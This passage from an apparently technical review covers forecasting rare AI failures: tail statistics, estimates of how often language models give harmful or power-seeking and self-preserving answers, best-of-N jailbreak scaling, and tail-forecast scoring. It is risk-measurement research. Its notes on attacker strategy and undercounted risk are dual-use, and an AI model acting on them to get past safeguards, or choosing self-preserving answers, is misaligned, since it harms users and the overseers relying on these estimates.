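*Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues, 2025) combines this distribution with forest weights. The weight of each maximum depends on the conditions of the observation that produced it. In one simulation, 90,000 observations in blocks of 40 gave 2,250 maxima. At the 0.9995 level, the method's mean absolute error was 24.9, compared with 71.8 and 68.7 for two ordinary forests. The median absolute errors were much closer, at 25.5 for the method and 31.7 and 31.1 for the ordinary forests, so occasional huge errors by the ordinary forests account for most of the difference in the means.

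These results are weak evidence for the method. At the 0.99 level, all three methods had mean errors above 12, although the true quantiles for most conditions lie between about 4 and 8. A likely reason is that the paper's formula treats quantiles of block maxima as quantiles of individual outcomes. If an individual outcome has distribution function $F$, the maximum of $m$ independent ones has distribution function $F^m$. With blocks of 40, the 0.9995 quantile of an individual outcome is therefore the $0.9995^{40}$, or 0.98, quantile of a block's maximum. The formula uses the 0.9995 quantile of the maximum instead, which only one individual outcome in 80,000 exceeds.

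An application to a century of daily temperatures in Colorado avoids this problem, because both the forecasts and the test outcomes were monthly maxima. The method again did better than the two ordinary forests. The fitted shape parameters were between −0.39 and −0.12, which implies an upper limit on temperature. Neither the simulations nor the application included the extremal forest or boosting, so they don't show whether block maxima work better than a GPD. The results were also sensitive to block size.

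Mixing conditions within a block can also leave the forecaster with little data on the tail of the less variable condition. Suppose half the queries produce outcomes with twice the spread of the other half, and both halves follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. In blocks of 40, more than 80% of the maxima come from the half with the wider spread.

*Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression* (Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimated shape at fixed conditions approaches the true one as the number and size of the blocks grow. But the proof assumes that all observations in a block have the same conditions. A developer could satisfy this by forming blocks within each language or type of query, but would then have fewer maxima for each.

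### New mechanisms of failure

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the worst failures may come from a different mechanism than the failures in the data. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes files by mistake, and the losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 dollars. But in one incident in 10,000, it wipes a whole server, which costs 100,000 dollars. A sample of 1,000 incidents has a 90% chance of containing no wiped server. A GPD with the correct shape for the file deletions, which is zero, would put the 1-in-100,000 loss at about 11,500 dollars and give practically no chance of a loss above 50,000 dollars, when the true chance is 1 in 10,000.

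This case is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the far end of the distribution, where only the wiped servers remain. But the threshold would have to lie above nearly all the ordinary losses, where the sample has no observations. Gupta and Deo acknowledge the same limit for their method, which may fail when different mechanisms dominate at different levels of severity.

Engelke and colleagues reply that where there are no data, any statistical guarantee requires additional assumptions. Other forecasts also rely on such assumptions, often unstated, as the tails of normal mixtures and quantile forests show. The GPD at least follows from a theorem that covers many distributions.

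A forecaster can also test part of the GPD assumption. If the model is correct, the transformed excesses

$$\frac{1}{\xi(x_i)}\ln\left(1+\frac{\xi(x_i)\,z_i}{\sigma(x_i)}\right)$$

follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the conditions. Velthoen and colleagues plotted the quantiles of these values for the rainfall data against the exponential ones. The boosted model fitted well at all seven stations, and better than a model with constant parameters. Tests of tail calibration can make a similar comparison on new outcomes.

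Such checks can reveal a bad threshold or a wrong shape, but only within the range of the data. In the coding agent example, a sample without a wiped server would pass all of them. Knowledge of how failures happen can help with events that are missing from the sample. Engelke and colleagues cite evidence from weather forecasting, where physics-based models generalise better to record-breaking events than AI models that learn only from past data. A developer who knows that the agent has permission to wipe a server can estimate the probability of that failure separately and add it to the forecast. The GPD then has to describe only the losses from file deletions, for which there are data.

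## How accurate are forecasts of rare harmful outputs?

Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities among the queries in a small test to forecast what will happen over a much larger number of queries. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question.

### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

Suppose a deployment consists of $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

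- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries, $\max_i p_i$.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

These measures can differ widely. In the earlier example of a million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, the aggregate risk is 63%, but the worst-query risk is only one in a million and no query exceeds the threshold of 0.5.

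All three forecasts come from one function, $Q(n)$, defined so that one query in $n$ has an elicitation probability above $Q(n)$. The forecast of worst-query risk for $n$ queries is $Q(n)$. The forecast of behaviour frequency is $1/n'$, where $Q(n')=\tau$. For aggregate risk, the method samples elicitation probabilities at random, from the test results for common queries and from the forecast for queries rarer than any in the test.

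### A line through the ten highest scores

The Gumbel-tail method first converts each elicitation probability to an elicitation score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and can take any value. It then assumes that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is a straight line:

$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. The share of queries scoring above $Q(n)$ is $1/n$ by definition, so each tenfold increase in $n$ raises the forecast score by the same amount and multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor.

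Suppose the top 1% of queries in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least $10^{-4}$. For simplicity, this example fits the line to these two points alone. The tenfold increase in queries changes the exponent from $-6$ to $-4$, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 2/3.

| Queries | Exponent ($-\log_{10}p$) | Worst-query risk |
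|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

On the same line, one query in about 2.4 billion has an elicitation probability above 50%. If the line describes all the queries, their mean elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million, and the aggregate risk over a million queries is 74%. Aggregate risk depends only on the mean, as in the earlier case of independent queries answered once. But about nine-tenths of this mean comes from queries rarer than one in a thousand, so the forecaster has to know the tail to calculate it.

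A straight line here means that the scores have an exponential tail, which is a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues expect a straight line by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Searching through more queries for the worst one resembles adding optimisation steps. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but only tests can show whether it holds.

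### Tests on up to 500,000 queries

In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal fit, which treats the elicitation scores as normally distributed and estimates their mean and standard deviation from all the scores in the test.

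| Average error, in powers of ten | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of 250. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal fit hardly improved, because extra queries mostly add information about the middle of the distribution.

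The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases. The log-normal fit did so in 72%, often by a larger margin. For behaviour frequency, the log-normal fit was off by a factor of 2,000 or more on average, compared with about 6 for the Gumbel-tail method. A moderate error in a high quantile becomes a huge error when the forecaster estimates what fraction of queries exceed a fixed threshold.

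These tests measured the probability of one target sentence, or of a key word in it, which a model's token probabilities give directly. But a different sentence with the same content would be just as useful to a real user. In a smaller test on 10,000 queries for each subject, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted any answer that contained the key word. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when they used the highest probability in the test as the forecast. The errors are much smaller than in the main tests partly because the probabilities were higher, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

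They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions when given one of 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). For the worst system prompt, their forecasts were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When they averaged the model's answers over several questions, neither method was clearly better.

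All the models in these tests were versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 from 2024, and newer models may have tails of a different shape. The forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the number of queries tested. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extrapolate six orders of magnitude.

### Missing error bars

The Gumbel-tail method gives only a point forecast, which in the example is 6.5% for the highest elicitation probability among a million random queries. Even if the line in the example were exactly right, that highest probability would vary between samples of a million queries, with a 90% interval from 3.6% to 20%.

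Uncertainty about the line adds to that. If the tail is exactly exponential, the most efficient estimate of its scale from ten scores has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%. If the measured value at 1,000 queries is held fixed, changing the scale by one standard error moves the forecast for a million queries from 6.5% to either 1.8% or 16%. A developer who would delay release at 10% could therefore either delay or go ahead. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates, but their forecasts don't include any.

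### When the line is too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on user prompts labeled toxic in a public data set of chatbot conversations. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model begins its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

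Their analysis divides the error into parts with different causes. One part comes from random noise in the test set, which on average makes a forecast based on ten scores too high. The method assumes that a share $1/(M+1)$ of queries score above the highest of $M$ scores. That is correct on average for the share but not for its logarithm, which the line uses. The top scores therefore look more common than they typically are, and the forecast rises too fast. This could explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

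The second part comes from curvature. If the true tail is heavier than exponential, the line falls below it and the forecast is too low. If the tail is lighter, the forecast is too high.

The third and most dangerous part appears when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test missed, as the sample in the last section missed the coding agent's wiped servers. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries, so a line fitted to them cannot reveal the rare kind.

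Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that forecasts can be far too low even when the two distributions are nearly identical by common overall measures. If two queries per million in deployment are of a kind that never occurs in the test, the highest score among a million deployment queries will probably come from that kind, and it can be arbitrarily far above the forecast. Attackers who adapt to a model's weaknesses create this sort of difference.

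Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that a line fitted to results from a small test predicts its worst scores on a larger set. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that hardly changed the model reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2. However, training a model to be predictable can also make it less safe. In an experiment where models had to keep a password secret, training without a constraint on risk cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Their main methods include such a constraint.

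### Ten thousand answers to the same query

A forecast of this kind must start from accurate elicitation probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much a single answer can miss. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful queries, without tricks to get around refusals. They recorded each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers per query.

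| Model | Harmful most likely answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of queries | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe from their most likely answers, but not after 10,000 samples.

Part of the increase could come from mistakes by the judge, a language model that decided which answers were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of queries with only safe answers would appear to have at least one harmful answer. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge made fewer errors than that on their answers, but when harmful answers are this rare, even a very accurate judge's decisions need to be checked.

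### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a second model, the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference. Let $h(z)$ be 1 if answer $z$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, let $\pi(z)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $z$, and let $q(z)$ be the probability that the proposal gives it. The estimated elicitation probability from $k$ answers is

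$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(z_i)}{q(z_i)}\,h(z_i).$$

An answer that the proposal gives 2,000 times as often as the original model counts for 1/2,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the proposal gives each of those harmful answers 2,000 times as often, so that 20% of its answers are harmful. About 100 of 500 answers from the proposal will then be harmful. The estimate is 100/(500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers for the same precision, and 500 plain samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

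The reduction in sampling is smaller in practice because the proposal doesn't increase the probability of every harmful answer equally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the proposals were altered versions of the original models. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating the probability of flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions.

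The brute-force check used 10,000 answers per query, so it can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. For one query, the estimated probability was $5\times10^{-12}$, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could verify. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems.

A proposal that misses some harmful answers creates a more serious problem, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. In the example, suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the proposal gives only once in 10,000 samples. A test of 500 samples then has a 95% chance of including none of that kind, in which case the estimate is about half the true value. The other 5% of the time, one such answer usually appears with a weight of 1/2, and the estimate is about ten times too high. These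 rare overestimates offset the frequent underestimates, so the estimate is still right on average over many tests.

It is hard to guess what the missing answers will look like. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) examined texts with extreme readability scores from a small model trained on simple stories. Many were highly repetitive and unlike anything a person would write, yet the model gave them a high probability. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of using a proposal. They regularly shift their sampling towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. The method depends on recognising such answers early, and they use signals from inside the model to do this.

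### From tested queries to new ones

An accurate elicitation probability for one query may be a poor predictor of the probability for a similar query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also tested 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 queries. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in ten million to 28%. With 100 samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a subset of the original queries, and to 61% when the researchers used the worst rewording of each.

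They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability at or below $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts closely followed the results on the other 70% of queries.

This is an easier problem than the one Jones and colleagues tried to solve. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the formula uses the observed shares without extending the tail, so it gives no probability to anything above the highest value in the test. The random split also put rewordings of almost every query in both sets, so the deployment queries were new only in their wording. Keeping all versions of a query in the same set would have better tested forecasts for new subjects.

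*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes estimating a single rare event from forecasting how risk grows with scale. Importance sampling could give Jones and colleagues' method the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of one target sentence. More accurate inputs would reduce the noise in the ten highest scores, but they would not reveal a kind of query missing from the test.

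### Repeated attempts and the density near zero

So far, the dangerous queries have been the ones with the highest elicitation probabilities. For an attacker who keeps repeating the same harmful requests until each succeeds, the other end of the distribution matters. After $k$ independent attempts at a query with elicitation probability $p$, the chance of no success is $(1-p)^k$. The expected share of queries with at least one success is therefore

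$$1-E\bigl[(1-p)^k\bigr],$$

where the average runs over queries. As in the earlier example of repeated queries, the mean of $p$ is not enough. The table compares two sets of queries that both have a mean elicitation probability of 10%. In the first, every query has exactly that probability. In the second, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 3.6, which puts many queries close to zero.

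| Attempts per query | No success yet, all at 10% | No success yet, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 25% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 10% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to explain a puzzling result from earlier experiments. For any one query, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, $k$. But in experiments on mathematics problems and on attacks against chatbots, the average of this chance over many queries fell much more slowly, as a power of $k$.

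The explanation lies in the density of $p$ near zero. Suppose it is approximately $c\,p^{b-1}$ for small $p$. When $k$ is large, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$ for the queries that still matter, and

$$E\bigl[(1-p)^k\bigr]\approx\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,c\,p^{b-1}\,dp=c\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a number that depends only on $b$. Easy queries drop out quickly, and those that remain are harder and harder. The more of them there are near zero, the smaller $b$ is and the more slowly the curve falls. In the table, $b$ is 0.4, so each tenfold increase in attempts eventually leaves $10^{-0.4}$, or 40%, of the remaining queries unbroken. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in $k$ can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

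The data include one exception, a Llama 3 model on which attacks succeeded for all 159 harmful requests within the available number of attempts. No request had a success probability near zero to slow the average decline, so the share of requests on which every attack had failed fell faster than any power law.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mean number of attempts needed to break a random query is infinite when $b$ is 1 or less. In the beta example, half the queries break within about 15 attempts, but a few take so long that they make the mean infinite. An attacker with a fixed number of attempts therefore gets the most successes by moving to another query after each failure, as Meir and colleagues prove for independent attempts.

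### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

A straightforward way to forecast success over many attempts is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that this often predicts success rates above 100%. The points on the curve aren't independent because they come from the same samples, and the early part of the curve may not yet follow the final power law. Schaeffer and colleagues' method of fitting the distribution of $p$ did better, but its forecasts were too low for large numbers of attempts.

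Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and failures on each query. This treats no successes in 20 attempts as weaker evidence than none in 200, while a method that uses observed success rates treats both as zero. They also give more attempts to the hardest queries, because those determine the curve at large $k$. Their forecasts were closest to the truth on mathematics, programming and harmful requests.

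Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a similar method on several kinds of attack. If a share $s$ of queries is still unbroken after $n$ attempts, the forecast for the share unbroken after a larger number $N$ is

$$s\left(\frac nN\right)^{b}.$$

If $s$ is 25% after 100 attempts and $b=0.4$, the forecast of $s$ after 1,000 attempts is 10%, as in the table. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per query to forecast success rates at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against one model, an attack that was less successful than another on the first attempt was more successful by the fifteenth.

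These are the most accurate forecasts in this area, but they cover only a tenfold increase, on the same queries. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers describe one set of queries under one attack and may change if the queries or the attack change. Kazdan and colleagues had only 10,000 attempts per query for checking, too few to measure probabilities below about one in 10,000.

The beta distribution also implies that every query will eventually produce a harmful output if it is repeated enough times. In the example, it forecasts that 4% of queries will withstand 10,000 attempts. If the 10% that withstood 1,000 attempts had an elicitation probability of exactly zero, the true figure would stay at 10% however many more attempts were made. A hundred attempts per query are too few to tell whether a query's probability is zero or one in 100,000, but an attacker with a million attempts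 would almost certainly succeed if it were one in 100,000.

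## How can a predictive distribution be checked against outcomes?

A forecaster with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can test whether the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies and use scoring rules to rank competing forecasts. The standard versions of these checks mostly measure accuracy in the middle of the distribution. Checking the tail requires different tools and far more data.

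### The probability integral transform

For each past forecast, we can compute $F(y)$, the probability the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. This number is called the probability integral transform, or PIT. If a forecast put 80% of its probability on benchmark scores of 52 or less, and the model scored 52, the PIT value is 0.8. When forecasts are calibrated, their PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

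The usual check is a histogram of the quantile, from 0 to 1, at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. With 200 forecasts and ten bins, each bin should hold about 20 values, and counts between 12 and 28 are within ordinary random variation. A U-shaped histogram means too many outcomes landed in the tails, so the forecasts were too narrow. A hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope means they were too high or too low. An error in the far tail is hard to see, because only about two of the 200 outcomes should exceed their forecast's 0.99 quantile, and both fall in the last bin.

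Discrete outcomes, such as scores on a benchmark with few questions, need an adjustment because their PIT values bunch together even if the forecasts are perfect. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard solution, which is to draw the PIT value at random between the forecast probability of a score below the actual one and the forecast probability of a score at or below it. If these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.55, the PIT value is a random number between them.

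### How errors cancel in a flat histogram

A flat histogram doesn't prove that any single forecast was right. For example, suppose a model's score follows a normal distribution $G$ with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster tosses a coin to choose up or down, then issues an equal mixture of $G$ and a copy of $G$ shifted 10 points in that direction. Statisticians call this the unfocused forecaster.

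If $a$ is the $u$ quantile of the forecast with the downward shift, then $a+10$ is the $u$ quantile of the forecast with the upward shift. The outcome therefore falls at or below the stated quantile with probability

$$\tfrac12\,G(a)+\tfrac12\,G(a+10)=u,$$

where the equality holds because the left-hand side is also the first forecast's cumulative probability at $a$. The PIT histogram is perfectly flat, but every forecast is wrong. The true chance of a score above 70 is 2.3%, while the forecasts give either 9.1% or 1.2%. A developer who holds a model back when this chance exceeds 5% would be deciding by coin toss.

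Errors under different conditions, such as two languages, can cancel in the same way. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the forecasts by condition and repeating the check within each group.

In one of their examples, outcomes follow an exponential distribution whose rate varies from case to case, and a forecaster who ignores the rate always gives a 3.9% chance of an outcome above 5. That probability is right on average, and the forecast passes every check that pools the cases. But the true chance is 8.2% when the rate is 0.5 and 0.06% when the rate is 1.5. Checking low-rate and high-rate cases separately would reveal the error.

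### What three scores reward

The log score, the CRPS and a Brier score at one threshold are all proper, but they penalise different errors. Suppose two forecasts of weekly failures both put 90% of their probability on 100 failures or fewer, and are identical over that range. The first puts the remaining 10% near 120 failures, and the second puts it near 1,000.

| Penalty | Tail near 120 | Tail near 1,000 |
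|---|---|---|
| Brier score at a threshold of 100, quiet week with 50 failures | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Part of the CRPS from thresholds above 100, quiet week | 0.2 | 9 |
| Brier score at a threshold of 100, bad week with 1,000 failures | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Part of the CRPS from thresholds above 100, bad week | 896 | 729 |

The Brier score at a threshold of 100 depends only on the stated chance of exceeding 100, so both forecasts get the same score every week. The log score depends only on the density at the actual outcome. It is the same for both forecasts in a quiet week, but in a bad week it is infinite for the forecast that put no density near 1,000.

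The CRPS is measured in failures, so a far tail worsens a forecast's score in every quiet week and improves it only in a bad one. If every week is either quiet or has about 1,000 failures, the forecast with the far tail has a better average CRPS only if more than 5% of weeks are bad. A developer who only needs to know whether failures will exceed 100 can use the Brier score, but one who has to budget for the cost of every failure needs a score that also depends on how far the tail extends.

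### Why no proper score can reliably separate tail classes

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule can reliably reveal whether a forecast's tail is light or heavy.

Let $G$ be a light-tailed distribution and $H$ a heavier-tailed one. Mix a small share $\lambda$ of $H$ into $G$ to get $M=\lambda H+(1-\lambda)G$. The chance of exceeding $y$ under $M$, divided by the chance under $G$, is

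$$(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\frac{P_H(Y>y)}{P_G(Y>y)}.$$

The fraction grows without limit as $y$ rises, so $M$ belongs to a heavier tail class than $G$, however small $\lambda$ is.

The expected score hardly changes, however. As before, let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected penalty for forecasting $P$ when the truth is $Q$. If the truth is a mixture, the expected penalty is the same mixture of penalties, so

$$S(M,M)=\lambda S(M,H)+(1-\lambda)S(M,G).$$

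Because the rule is proper, $S(M,M)\le S(G,M)$ and $S(H,H)\le S(M,H)$. Writing $S(G,M)$ as a mixture too and rearranging gives

$$S(M,G)-S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\bigl[S(G,H)-S(H,H)\bigr].$$

The expression in brackets doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so as long as it is finite, we can choose $\lambda$ to bring the penalty for forecasting $M$ when the truth is $G$ as close as we like to the best possible penalty.

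For example, let $G$ be a standard normal and $H$ a Student-t with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. For the log score, the expression in brackets is about 0.195. With $\lambda=0.001$, forecasting the mixture instead of the true normal worsens the expected log score by at most 0.0002, but it raises the forecast probability of exceeding six standard deviations from one in a billion to about one in a million.

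Asking forecasters for the shape parameter alone doesn't help either. Suppose some score always gave the true shape a lower expected penalty than any other report. Let $H$ have a larger shape parameter than $G$, and let the true distribution be the mixture $(1-\lambda)G + \lambda H$. A mixture takes the larger of its components' shape parameters, so the true shape is $H$'s whenever $\lambda > 0$. The expected penalties for reporting $G$'s shape and $H$'s shape both change linearly with $\lambda$. $G$'s shape has the lower penalty at $\lambda=0$ and $H$'s at $\lambda=1$, so the penalties are equal at some $\lambda$ in between. At that $\lambda$, reporting the true shape is no better than reporting $G$'s, which contradicts the assumption.

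Allen and colleagues extended the result, showing that combining several scoring rules doesn't avoid the problem. The practical damage is limited because, as Brehmer and Strokorb note, users usually need a high quantile or an expected shortfall, which scores can assess better than a tail class. The pinball loss works for any fixed quantile, and expected shortfall can be scored jointly with its quantile. In the example, the 0.999 quantile is almost the same for the normal and the mixture. A developer can therefore score forecasts of a 1-in-1,000 level, but a good score at that level is no evidence that the same forecasts are right about one in a billion.

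### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters by whether they predicted the disasters that occurred favours those who always predict disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a signal and random noise, and the signal accounts for a third of the variance. The ideal forecaster knows the signal and forecasts the correct distribution. Another forecaster ignores the signal and always issues the overall distribution, a standard normal. An alarmist knows the signal but shifts every forecast up by 2.5.

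| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | CRPS, all outcomes | Squared error, largest 5% | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 0.46 | 2.12 | 0.96 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.99 | 0.57 | 4.30 | 1.48 |
| Alarmist | 6.96 | 2.05 | 1.61 | 0.79 |

The alarmist is by far the worst forecaster overall but looks best on the extreme outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, mostly because their noise happened to be high. Nobody could have forecast the noise, so the ideal forecasts for these cases average 0.7, while the alarmist's average 3.2. This problem shrinks when outcomes are highly predictable, because the ideal forecast is then close to the outcome even in extreme cases.

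The same thing happens if we multiply a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome. If the true density is $g$, the forecast with the best expected score has a density proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$. If the weight is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the best strategy is to give no probability to outcomes below the threshold. Reviewing only which experts foresaw a serious AI incident would create this incentive.

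*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that sorting forecasts by outcome and comparing the groups is misleading, even when the set of forecasts is complete. Sorting by forecast avoids this problem. For example, a developer could take every case in which a forecaster gave at least a 10% chance of a serious failure and count how many of those failures occurred.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

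A score can emphasise extremes and remain proper if the weight applies to thresholds. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz.$$

With $w(z)=1$ above a threshold $r$ and 0 below it, the score depends only on the forecast's probabilities above $r$, but every case counts toward the average. The score therefore penalizes the alarmist whenever nothing extreme happens. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with $r$ at the 0.95 quantile, the average score was 0.018 for the ideal forecaster, 0.019 for the one who ignored the signal and 0.575 for the alarmist.

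The weighting distinguishes the alarmist from the other two but hardly separates those two from each other. The censored likelihood score, a weighted form of the log score, separates them better, at 0.164 and 0.204. It equals $-\ln f(y)$ for outcomes above $r$ and $-\ln F(r)$ for the rest, so a forecaster can't improve it by changing only the shape of the distribution below $r$.

Weighted scores don't necessarily make a comparison more sensitive. Lerch and colleagues also simulated normally distributed outcomes and tested whether different scores could distinguish the true distribution from a Student-t with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. When the weights covered only the far tail, the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. The likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two fully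 specified distributions when one of them is true. The logarithm of that ratio is the total difference in log scores, so a score that ignores the middle of the distribution discards evidence.

All real forecasts are wrong to some degree, and one can have a better overall log score than another because it is more accurate in the middle of the distribution, even if it is less accurate in the tail. A score weighted toward the tail is useful for choosing the forecast that is more accurate there.

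### Tail calibration

Scores rank forecasts, but even the best available forecast may give unreliable probabilities of extremes. Allen and colleagues therefore define tail calibration, which divides the check at a high threshold $t$ into two parts. The occurrence ratio compares the number of outcomes above $t$ with the number the forecasts implied:

$$\frac{\sum_i\mathbf 1\{y_i>t\}}{\sum_i\bigl(1-F_i(t)\bigr)}.$$

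If 1,000 forecasts each gave a 1% chance of exceeding $t$ and 15 outcomes did, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecasts gave too low a probability. For the outcomes above $t$, the excess PIT checks how far above it they went:

$$\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}.$$

Forecasts are tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the excess PIT values become evenly spread as the threshold $t$ approaches the highest possible outcome. In practice, a forecaster has to check this at a few high thresholds.

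Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration. The unfocused forecaster has a flat PIT histogram but assigns scores above 70 an average probability of 5.1%. Their true probability is 2.3%, so the occurrence ratio there is 0.44.

Both parts of the check are necessary. Forecasts that double the true probability of every outcome above $t$ have perfect excess PIT values but an occurrence ratio of 0.5. Forecasts can also predict the right number of extremes but assign the high probabilities to the wrong cases. The occurrence ratio is then 1, but in one of Allen and colleagues' examples, the excess PIT values cluster near 1 as the threshold rises because the actual extremes are far larger than the forecasts for those cases implied.

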